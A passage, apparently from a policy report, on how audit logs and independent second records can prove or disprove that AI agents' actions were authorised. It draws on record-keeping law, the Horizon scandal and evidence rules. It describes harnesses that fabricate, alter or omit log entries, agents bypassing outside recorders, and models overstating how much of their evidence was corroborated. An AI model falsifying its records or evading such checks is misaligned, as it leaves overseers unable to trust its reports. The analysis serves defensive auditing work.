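The models also overstated the share of their evidence that was corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answer and mark whether those passages rested on more than the agent's own words. An auditor who uses a model to review logs may therefore get a correct answer with a misleading account of the evidence for it.

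### What a second record added

The researchers also tested a second writer, a party or system outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. They used a set of logging programs in the sandbox, the closed test environment where the agents ran. One logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed.

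A script then compared the two records. Items found only in the outside record were ones the harness had left out, while items found only in the harness's record had been fabricated or changed.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The script found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changed entries and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported missing content in 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped a tool call in each.

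The false-alarm rate was low only after the researchers adjusted the script's exemptions. In an earlier test on other records, the script flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions they had chosen beforehand. Most of the 37 contained a final output that the harness never sends back to the model. After the researchers exempted that and other harmless differences, the script flagged only one record. A company would probably need to make similar adjustments for its own log format. Even zero false alarms in 84 records is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

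The position of the second writer also matters. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the record of messages to the model contained the same falsehood as the harness's log. The other program had recorded that the test ended with an error, which exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where it occurred. Similarly, if the payables agent's harness falsely reported to both the model and the log that money had gone to the supplier's old account, the company would need the bank's record to find out where the money went.

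These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with five harnesses and one operator. A script made most of the alterations, one per record. A company's agents may run for days across many systems, where matching entries is harder. But payments have amounts and account numbers that software can compare easily.

The researchers also kept the outside record themselves, and a dishonest operator in their position could have rewritten it. To check it, they obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the strictest test, and every copy matched the record. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

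### Why a company's own log can't prove completeness

Zhao proves a more general limit with the same-records lemma, which the proof about the missing account number also used. If two possible histories leave identical records but the company's claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule (one that is never wrong) must return "undecidable" for both.

Suppose the manufacturer claims that a manager approved every payment its agent made in June, and the auditor reads only the company's own log:

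1. In history A, the agent made 400 payments, all approved, and the log lists all 400.
2. In history B, the agent also made one unapproved payment, which the harness left out. The log lists the same 400 payments.
3. The claim is true in A and false in B, but the records are identical, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

Corollary 1 generalises this. If the agent could always have taken one more unapproved action without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, no sound rule can return "supported". This can hold even when the auditor has some independent records. For example, a complete statement for one bank account can't rule out an unapproved payment if the agent can also pay from another account.

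Corollary 3 extends the result to sealed logs. The software calculates the hash chain from the log, so if L is the log and h its final fingerprint:

L(A) = L(B), so h(L(A)) = h(L(B))

The signatures are also valid in both histories, and an outside checkpoint can't distinguish them because the company would have sent the same fingerprint in each. An auditor therefore can't use signatures, chains and checkpoints to justify a finding of "supported" when the agent could have taken an unrecorded action.

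As before, the proofs assume that the independent records are accurate and beyond the company's control. They also assume that the company may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. This second assumption favours companies, since the agent's software can also write false entries. Without that assumption, a company's own log would be even weaker evidence, because more false histories would be consistent with the same log.

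As with the missing account number, a financial auditor could accept less than certainty. But the result is a good reason not to describe a sealed log as proof that every action was authorised. That claim is much easier to disprove, because a single payment in the bank's records is enough if a complete record of approvals contains no approval for it.

### Is a signed log enough?

Some developers present signed logs as sufficient. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) specifies a package with a hash-chained log, a signature and a script to check them, and calls it "cryptographic proof of AI agent sessions". *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes keeping the signing key in a protected part of the system that the model can't reach, so an attacker who takes over the model can't forge earlier entries. The paper concludes that agents could prove their history without a trusted third-party auditor.

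The case for trusting the log is strongest when the dispute is about later editing. A manufacturer that sent a checkpoint to its auditor in June can't rewrite its June log in September to match the bank's records. This makes comparing the log with other records more useful. But InterSAGE guarantees the log's integrity only up to the moment of a breach, and the disputed payment may well come after that.

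The argument would be stronger if the software had to write an entry before each action. Sharif's draft requires this for payments by high-risk systems, with a second entry afterwards for the result. The first entry would help with accidental gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a support ticket from a service. The service creates the ticket, but the agent's software crashes before saving the result. If the software had logged the request beforehand, the auditor would know to check with the service what happened.

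However, a faulty harness could skip the earlier entry too. A separate gateway could prevent this by writing the entry itself before forwarding the request, so the auditor would no longer rely on the harness's log alone. Sharif also considers logs that agents write about themselves weaker evidence, and recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key for deployments that need more trust.

### Banks, gateways and other second writers

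Many companies already deal with systems that could serve as second writers:

| Second writer | What its records can show | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Every payment from an account, with the amount and receiving account | Which agent or employee sent it, if they share a login |
| Mail gateway | The recipient, time and attachment of each email that passes through it | Emails sent through another service |
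| Authorisation server | Which login approved which access, and when | Whether the agent then acted |
| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what the model returned | What the harness did with the reply |

An auditor often needs several of these records. The bank can show that a payment happened, and the authorisation server can show whether someone approved it, if the grant includes the action details.

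It can also be hard to link an outside record to a particular agent. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), recording at gateways and other system boundaries covers more activity but needs extra information to link each event to an agent. In Zhao's invented email case, the firm's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the harness may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the account. A separate login for each agent would rule out some of these explanations.

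*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that any online service an agent uses should sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log, so that the record doesn't come only from the agent's own software. The cryptography takes about half a millisecond per call. Figuera admits that services have little incentive to take part, and that none had adopted the system when the draft appeared in May. Banks, by contrast, already have to keep payment records.

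A second record won't expose a false log if the people who keep the two records **collude**. If the treasurer and a bank employee agree to hide a payment, the company's log and the bank's statement will match. More independent records make this harder, because the receiving bank and the supplier also know about the payment. Figuera's system assumes that at least one service is honest. Even if one is, whoever runs the public log could return ten genuine receipts and withhold another ten, so the owner may need to search several logs or download a full copy.

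In Zhao's model, a mail gateway counts as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) is stricter and warns that an append-only log the operator controls still requires trust in the operator. Zhao's standard seems reasonable for catching a faulty agent, but it is too weak if the suspect is a director who can give orders to both teams.

**Failures** leave gaps that the other records may not fill. In another part of Zhao's example, the authorisation server loses an hour of records when the firm moves its storage. Nobody can tell whether an email sent during that hour was approved. Zhao classes that email as undecidable rather than unauthorised, because a missing record of approval doesn't show that nobody approved it.

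If the agent bypasses the second writer, the problem in Corollary 1 returns, because the agent could again take an unapproved action that no independent record would reveal. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues closed off every network route except the one through their logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A company could do something similar by keeping passwords and keys away from the agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service on another machine that holds the keys and the rules, and records every decision to allow or refuse a tool call.

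An administrator could still change the record even if the agent's other routes are blocked. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program on the user's own computer that records agents' actions and prevents the agents from altering the log. But a person with full control of the computer could stop the program and rebuild the log.

Some actions, such as reading a confidential file on the company's own server, also leave no record with a bank, email provider or other outside party. The company can have the file server keep its own log and send regular checkpoints to an outside party. An auditor could then compare the server's log with the agent's, but both would come from systems that the company controls.

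## Who should hold the records, and for how long?

A record kept outside the agent's software can settle a dispute only if its holder still has it and will hand it over. After Claude's false tip, the Philadelphia police had the entry on their website but not the sender's name, and only Anthropic could connect the entry to its sender. Regulators therefore have to decide who must keep which records.

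### Six possible holders

The ratings of cost and risk in this comparison are rough judgements:

| Holder | What it sees | Motive to alter or withhold | Cost | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own approvals, policies and agent logs | Strong if it made the mistake | Moderate | Moderate; it already has most of the data |
| Agent provider | Prompts, model output and tool calls, if it runs the agent | Strong if its software was at fault | High for full transcripts | High; it holds many customers' conversations |
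| Operator of the authorisation server | Who approved which access, and when | Weak, unless the server failed or the deployer runs it | Low; grants are small | Moderate; approvals show which services a person uses |
| Counterparty, such as a bank or merchant | The request it received and what it did | Moderate; it may have to bear the loss | Low; it keeps most of this anyway | Fairly low; it sees only its own transactions |
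| Independent archive | Whatever the others send | Weak, although the deployer may be paying it | An extra fee | Low for fingerprints, high for full records |
| Regulator | Whatever firms must report | Weak in most private disputes | High | High; one database covers everyone |

The deployer should keep the main file, even though it has a motive to edit the records. No other party has the authority matrix, minutes and policies that show who was entitled to give permission.

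But the deployer's file is rarely enough on its own. When the agent bought the wrong printer ink, the bank knew the price, the merchant knew which cartridges it had sold, and the agent's provider knew which printer the customer had named. The bank isn't neutral either, because it avoids a refund if its records show valid consent. However, its interests usually conflict with the customer's, so the bank and the customer are unlikely to produce the same false record.

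An independent archive has less reason to favour either side, but it can store only what it receives, including any false entries from the harness.

### The rule for US broker-dealers

SEC Rule 17a-4 is the main record-keeping rule for broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, publishes the rule under the title *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

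The rule covers evidence of permission as well as records of trades. For at least three years, a firm must keep powers of attorney and any other evidence that a customer gave someone discretion over an account. It must also keep copies of the business communications it sends and any approvals of them. A similar rule for AI agents would cover mandates, grants and approvals of emails.

Broker-dealers used to have to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). Since 2023, they have been able to use a system with a complete audit trail instead, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). The trail records every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must be able to recreate the original record. If a clerk raised an agent's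 limit from $25,000 to $50,000, the trail would show both figures, the time and the clerk's name.

The SEC expected the audit-trail option to let many firms use their ordinary business systems. The option is practical for grants of authority, which people often narrow or withdraw. But an administrator who could edit both a record and its trail could hide a change, so companies that choose this option for agents should also regularly send fingerprints of their records to an outside party.

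Neither option shows that the firm recorded every action, because the system must automatically verify the "completeness and accuracy" of only the processes for storing and retaining records.

Rule 17a-4 also deals with firms that fail to produce their records. Someone must sign an undertaking to give regulators access, including by downloading the records if the firm does not. The signer used to have to be a third party, but can now be a senior executive with access to the records. The executive can name up to two deputies and three specialists but remains responsible. An executive's undertaking is probably adequate for routine disputes about an agent, but an outsider is the better choice when the firm's executives are under suspicion.

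### When a vendor holds the records

A company that stores a broker-dealer's records must file its own undertaking with the SEC, acknowledging that the records belong to the broker-dealer and agreeing to let the SEC examine them. Cloud providers can file a lighter version, in which they promise to help with access and not to impede it, but only if the broker-dealer can reach its records independently. A broker-dealer that has to ask its cloud provider to decrypt or transfer the files does not meet this condition.

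Businesses that buy agents need similar terms in their contracts, because the vendor may have the only copy of the prompts and tool calls. The contract should state that:

- the records belong to the customer;
- the customer can download them in a usable format without the vendor's help;
- the customer's auditors and regulators have the same access;
- the vendor will give notice before deleting anything, and will hand over the records if the contract ends or the vendor closes.

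The last term matters because many agent vendors are young companies. Under Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer that stops trading must still keep its records for the rest of the required period. A broker-dealer that outsources its record-keeping remains responsible for it, and the same should be true of a deployer.

A service provider's customers often rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the provider's controls that affect their financial reporting. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks when vendors build agents into accounting systems.

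One reason is that the auditor tests controls against a list of objectives, which may not mention agents. Suppose one objective is that only authorised users can release payments. The vendor could meet it even if the agent and a clerk shared an account, which would make their payments indistinguishable.

A SOC 1 report also assumes that customers operate certain controls themselves, so the vendor could receive a clean report even if nobody at the manufacturer reviewed the payments its agent had flagged. KPMG expects companies to depend more on people carrying out these controls as vendors add AI. The report may not cover subcontractors, such as the developer of the underlying language model, so KPMG advises customers to obtain separate reports from the important ones.

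Before relying on a SOC 1 report, the manufacturer should list the ways its agent could act without permission and match each one to a control in the report. It should also ask which of the agent's actions the vendor logs and how long the vendor keeps the logs. AI certifications are no substitute, since KPMG says they generally don't address the risks in a particular financial process.

### Reporting everything to a regulator

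Regulators could also collect the records themselves. The largest example in US finance is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the agency required it in 2012 because combining records from separate systems was slow and prone to error.

Brokers and exchanges both report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They report an order's origin, each time a firm passes it on, any change or cancellation, and the final trade. The CAT uses identifiers to link these events into one history, so if a broker reports sending an order but no exchange reports receiving it, the gap is visible. The CAT therefore compares separately written records on a national scale, which a company's own log can't do.

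However, these events show what happened to an order, but not whether the customer had permitted it. The power of attorney stays in the broker's files. Even if a similar database for agents contained every payment and email, an investigator would still have to ask the company who had authorised them.

Cost is one of the main objections to the CAT. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cost-saving changes, including keeping data for less time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

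Much of the overrun came from volume. The original plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget comes to only about $1.60 per million events, so the expense comes from the number of records collected. A database of agents' actions could grow similarly, since one long task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The other main objection is data concentration. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* (2026), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy". *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the head of the American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

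Between 2020 and January 2026, the SEC dropped requirements to collect social security numbers, names, addresses and other personal details. Regulators who need to identify a customer now generally ask the broker through an older system called "blue sheets", and brokers normally have ten business days to reply. Collecting data on request reduces what the central database exposes, but the replies need protection too. An industry group told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

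On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, with funding from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, had asked for direct SEC control in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, which blames the current governance for cost overruns. The change might control costs better, but firms would report substantially the same data, and it would still be held in one place. Randall also mentions a recent lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data.

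The proposal would require most of the clocks that firms use to record trading to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and a rule like this would be useful for agents. In Zhao's invented email case, the mail gateway delivered an email four seconds after the user approved it. If the gateway's clock had been five seconds slow, it would have recorded the delivery before the approval, and an auditor could have classed the email as unauthorised.

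For most agents, giving regulators access on request is better than routine reporting. It costs less and exposes less data, and regulators would need the company's files anyway. Routine reporting might be justified for a narrow class of actions that could cause serious harm, if regulators had the staff to examine the reports.

### Leaving each record with the party that saw the event

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, propose that users, agents and outside services each produce records of their own behaviour. The records carry a shared identifier, so an auditor can later assemble them into one history. The draft describes four types:

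| Record | What it covers | Example for the €48,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and refusals | The manager tells the agent to pay approved invoices |
| Authorisation transition | Permission granted, narrowed, withdrawn or expired | The authorisation server records the €50,000 limit |
| Delegation | Authority passed to another agent | The orchestrator lets a second agent make this payment |
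| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The bank records the request it received |

The transition records are the most useful addition for proving authorisation. An auditor who reads them in order can see what the agent was permitted to do at any moment, including 14:05 on the day of the payment.

The draft treats the agent as untrusted, so a service must record the request it received rather than the agent's account of it. Important records also go to a transparency log, which accepts only additions and returns a signed receipt for each entry. If a company logged a grant of authority in June, it could use the receipt in a later dispute to prove that it had not written the grant after the dispute began. Kuehlewind and Birkholz allow one company to fill several roles but warn that an agent's operator and whoever records its actions could then collude. Their design can't help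 if every party colludes or if a service refuses to record what happened.

Another weakness is that its sample action record names the service and the operation, such as creating a calendar event, but gives no details of the event. A payment recorded this way would lack the amount and account number, just as it would under the AIMS minimum. The field names are only placeholders, so a later version could easily add these details. This version expired on 19 November, as IETF drafts do after six months, and leaves retention periods to later work.

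### A payment disputed in month twelve

Existing retention periods vary widely. Broker-dealers have to follow Rule 17a-4 and the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, which sets its default period in *4511. General Requirements*. The period for auditors of listed companies is in eCFR's *Retention of audit and review records*. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* traces the seven-year retention requirement for audit documentation to section 103 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

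| Record or right | Who it applies to | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | At least six months |
| Right to dispute an unauthorised payment under PSD2 | Payers | Up to 13 months after the money leaves the account |
| Powers of attorney, communications and their approvals | US broker-dealers | At least three years |
| Main ledgers | US broker-dealers | At least six years |
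| Terms of a customer's account | US broker-dealers | At least six years after the account closes |
| FINRA records with no other set period | US broker-dealers | At least six years |
| Audit papers | Auditors of US-listed companies | Seven years after the audit ends |

Suppose a consumer's agent makes an unwanted €89 payment on 10 January. The AI Act's logging duties don't cover a shopping agent, but its provider keeps logs for all its products for six months, so it deletes this one on 10 July. The customer notices and disputes the payment on 20 December. PSD2 requires customers to report a payment without undue delay once they discover it, and within 13 months of the debit. This customer has met both conditions.

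The bank will still have its payment record, because EU anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep transaction records for at least five years. But the log of what the customer asked for and what limit the agent was working under will be gone. That may leave the bank unable to prove consent and the customer unable to prove that the agent ignored an instruction.

Audits have the same problem. If the manufacturer deleted its agent's logs after six months, an auditor examining the previous year in January would find no logs from before July.

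A sensible minimum for full logs is the dispute period plus enough time to investigate, which comes to 18 months if the dispute period is 13 months and the investigation takes five. Companies should keep a smaller core of records for longer: the grant or mandate, the action details, the approval and the counterparty's receipt. Six or seven years would be reasonable for this core, since English law generally allows six years for breach of contract claims, and claims against an agent's supplier can therefore come much later than a payment dispute. Companies can't count on the auditor's papers to replace missing records, because those papers cover only the transactions the auditor examined.

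The retention period for a mandate should begin when the agent last uses it. Suppose a manager signs a standing mandate in January 2027 and the agent uses it until December 2030. If the company deleted the mandate three years after the signature, it would lose the proof of permission while the agent was still acting under it. Rule 17a-4 sets a similar period for compliance manuals, which firms must keep until three years after they stop using them.

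### Keeping proof without keeping everything

Longer retention conflicts with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. An agent's log can contain whole email threads, including messages from people who don't know the agent exists.

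The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. But this exception does not allow a company to keep every conversation in case someone sues. The manufacturer could justify keeping the account number and the approval for the €48,200 payment more easily than every email the agent read that day.

An outside archive can protect a record without seeing it by storing only its fingerprint, or hash. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want transparency logs to accept a hash alone, while the text stays elsewhere under the company's own controls. If the company deletes the text, it can't be recovered from the hash. Short entries, such as account numbers, also need to be hashed with the random values used in selective disclosure. Even a hash alone reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

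When records are kept in storage that nobody can erase, a company can encrypt each customer's records with a different key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy unreadable, including backups. Whoever controls the key can also destroy evidence this way, so a second person should approve the destruction and the company should record it. Encryption can also limit who reads the data. For example, an archive can store records that only a named auditor can open.

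Limiting the fields in a record reduces what each party learns. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving a user a different identifier at each service, so that services can't combine their records into a profile. When a request leaves a company, the company can replace the names of the people and agents behind it with a code and keep the key to the code inside the company. However, an auditor then needs that key to connect the records, and the company under investigation may be the one holding it. For important actions, the company could deposit an encrypted copy with an independent archive.

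Companies should choose which fields to keep based on the disputes that are likely to arise. If the shopping agent's provider kept only the merchant, the amount and the date, it would hold very little personal data, but it would have deleted the name of the printer, the one fact that could show whether the agent bought the wrong ink.

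## What should follow when the proof is missing or disputed?

If the shopping agent's provider has deleted the name of the printer, nobody can prove which cartridges the customer asked for, and the burden of proof determines who pays for the wrong ones. A provider that wins whenever the record is missing has little reason to keep it, so a record-keeping duty works only if the party that breaches it stands to lose something.

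In the Post Office Horizon scandal, the cost of bad records fell on people who had no control over them.

### How Horizon's errors became convictions

Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run branches of the UK's Post Office. From 1999, they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system developed by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office made sub-postmasters repay these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office brought about 700 of those cases itself.

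Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while eight weeks pregnant. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters against the Post Office, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied. An entry in a branch's accounts was therefore not proof that the sub-postmaster had made it. The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction more than ten years after she was imprisoned, and Parliament quashed many of the remaining convictions in 2024. Compensation had passed £1.2 billion, for 9,100 people, by the time the Post Office's chair issued *We apologise unreservedly*.

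English law made Horizon's records hard to challenge. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the traditional rule that, without evidence to the contrary, courts presume "mechanical instruments were in order" at the relevant time. The law was once stricter for computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer's record had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and since 2000 courts have applied the same presumption to computers.

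A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, sub-postmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find the errors. They also faced a much richer opponent. Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

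It is uncertain how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Judges and juries may simply have believed the computer. Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters, because a Post Office witness could have told the court that Horizon was working properly. The defence also needed access to the error reports.

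### Could the same thing happen with an agent?

Suppose the manufacturer accuses a clerk of helping a fraudster obtain the €48,200 payment. Its main evidence is the payables agent's log, according to which the clerk confirmed the new bank details. The clerk denies it but can't inspect the prompts, the model version or the harness. If a court presumes that the log is reliable, the clerk is in much the same position as a sub-postmaster.

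The presumption makes most sense for machines that rarely fail and whose failures are easy to see, such as a clock that has stopped. A language model's wrong answer can look just like a right one. Restoring section 69 would help only partly, because an agent can work as its developer intended and still exceed its mandate.

The UK government opened its review of the presumption in January 2025 and took evidence until April. It proposed reforming the rules for evidence that software generates, including AI, but not for material that a device only records, such as messages between people. An agent's log of its own decisions would probably fall under the reform. An email from an agent is harder to classify, because the mail server only recorded it but software wrote it.

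Baroness Chakrabarti proposed two amendments in the House of Lords this year and withdrew both. The first, in February, would have restored section 69 (Parallel Parliament). The second, in March, would have removed the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the March debate that the minister seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament). He also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules abroad, such as France's requirement that digital evidence be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

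On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with interested peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if every case with computer evidence required proof that the computer worked. The drafts are modest. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) places them in Part 20, on hearsay, and describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. The next set of rules, made in June, left Part 20 unchanged.

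The committee's concern is reasonable, because a speeding case shouldn't need a software engineer, but the March amendment largely met it by requiring proof only when someone could reasonably challenge the evidence. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, proposes three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for AI, and would put the burden on the prosecution. Either approach would be better for the clerk than the current rule, but the clerk would still need access to the agent's records. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how people could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence.

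### Certificates, signatures and lost files

US law makes machine records easy to introduce as evidence but does not presume that they are true. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, usually based on a hash that matches the original's. The other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. Unless it objects successfully, no witness has to authenticate the record in court.

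These certificates show that a record is what its owner says it is, but the other side can still argue that the contents are wrong or inadmissible. A sealed log or a copy with a matching hash can still contain a wrong amount. An engineer could also be much more confident certifying the code that records the time of each tool call than certifying the model's statement that an invoice was genuine.

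A proposed Rule 707 would cover the second kind of record. It would require AI-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony (*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*). But in May the responsible committee recommended no action yet and kept a revised version under study (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

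Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence in US federal civil cases. It applies if a party should have preserved the information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

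This protects companies from losing a case over an honest accident. However, the rule covers only information that once existed, so it doesn't apply to a company whose harness never logged the approval. A company that deleted its logs on schedule, before it could expect a dispute, is usually safe too.

The EU's eIDAS Regulation gives stronger legal effect to records that meet its "qualified" standard, which depends on providers that national authorities supervise. A qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a human can be the signatory, and the signing key must be under that person's control. If the finance manager signed the June mandate this way, it would be hard to deny having signed it. A signature that an agent's provider makes with its own key would not count as the customer's.

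Companies can use electronic seals instead. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from that company. A 2024 amendment added a presumption that entries in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order. If the manufacturer kept its grants in such a ledger, a fraudster who claimed that an approval came first would have to disprove the recorded order. But none of these presumptions covers whether the manager was entitled to approve €48,200, or whether the agent made another payment that nobody recorded.

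### What the new Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 goes further, because failing to disclose evidence can count against the party that holds it. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is normally liable, and for an agent that usually means its provider.

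Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The defendant can also seek evidence from the claimant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it then provides several presumptions:

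- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- It also presumes one if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
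- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Under a recital, the safety presumption also covers products without the logging functions that EU or national law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, a high-risk agent without those functions could therefore be presumed defective. For other agents, Article 9 has a gap similar to the one in Rule 37(e), since a provider can't disclose a log it never made.

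The Directive would not help with most of the disputes discussed so far. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If a consumer's agent wiped a family's photo collection, the family could claim the cost of recovering it. If the agent sent €500 to the wrong person, the loss would be purely financial and the Directive would not apply. The manufacturer could not recover its €48,200 under the Directive, because that loss is also purely financial and companies cannot claim. Privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own.

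Its method could still work for other disputes. A claimant makes a plausible case, the party with the records must then produce them, and refusing has a defined consequence.

### Should the deployer have to prove authorisation?

The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the deployer is that the deployer chose the agent and controls the records. Banks already have a similar burden under PSD2 when a customer denies authorising a payment.

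A company's choice to use an agent is a good reason to make it answer for what the agent does, but its control of the records is a better reason to make it produce the proof. The manufacturer chose to replace a clerk with an agent, set the agent's limits and saves money as a result. The customer who wanted printer ink also chose to use an agent. If choice alone decided who must produce the proof, that customer would have to prove what happened inside software that only the provider can inspect.

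The second premise often fails because vendors hold the records. Horizon was similar, since Fujitsu ran the system and the Post Office used its data in court. A deployer can insist on access before it signs a contract, but the clerk or an outside customer can't. The burden should therefore fall on the business that controls the records or could have secured access to them. If the vendor then fails to provide the records, the deployer can claim its loss from the vendor. For a consumer's shopping agent, the provider should bear the burden from the start.

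**False claims by customers** will sometimes succeed under this rule. Suppose a company receives 200 disputes a year, of which 40 are false. If it has good records for 98% of its agent's actions, and good records always defeat a false claim, about one false claim will succeed. If it has them for only half, about 20 will. The company can therefore avoid many of these losses by keeping good records. In practice, good records won't defeat every false claim, because a customer may say that someone else used their phone. A plausibility test like the one in Article 9 would remove the weakest claims before the company had to search its files.

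Small firms have a stronger objection, since a bakery with three employees can't run its own authorisation server or negotiate with a large vendor. But its customers shouldn't have to bear its agent's mistakes just because it is small. Regulators could reasonably accept simpler records from small firms, such as a saved instruction, a spending limit and the supplier's receipt, and require vendors to supply them in a standard form.

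A deployer may also want to prove that an action was *not* authorised. Suppose the bakery's agent orders 900 kg of flour, and the bakery tells the mill that the limit was 100 kg. If the mill had to prove authorisation, the bakery could escape a bad order by keeping no record of the limit. Missing records should count against the business that ought to have kept them, whether it claims the action was authorised or denies it.

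Criminal cases need a different rule, because the prosecution must prove guilt. A gap in a defendant's records may be evidence, but the prosecution should still have to prove its case. A company that accuses its own clerk should have to disclose the agent's known errors along with the log.

### Unauthorised, unproven or unrecorded

A dispute can end in three findings that need different consequences:

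| Finding | How it could arise for the €48,200 payment | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | Reliable records show that the manager approved only the supplier's old account | The company or bank bears the loss under the contract or payment law, and the company corrects the control |
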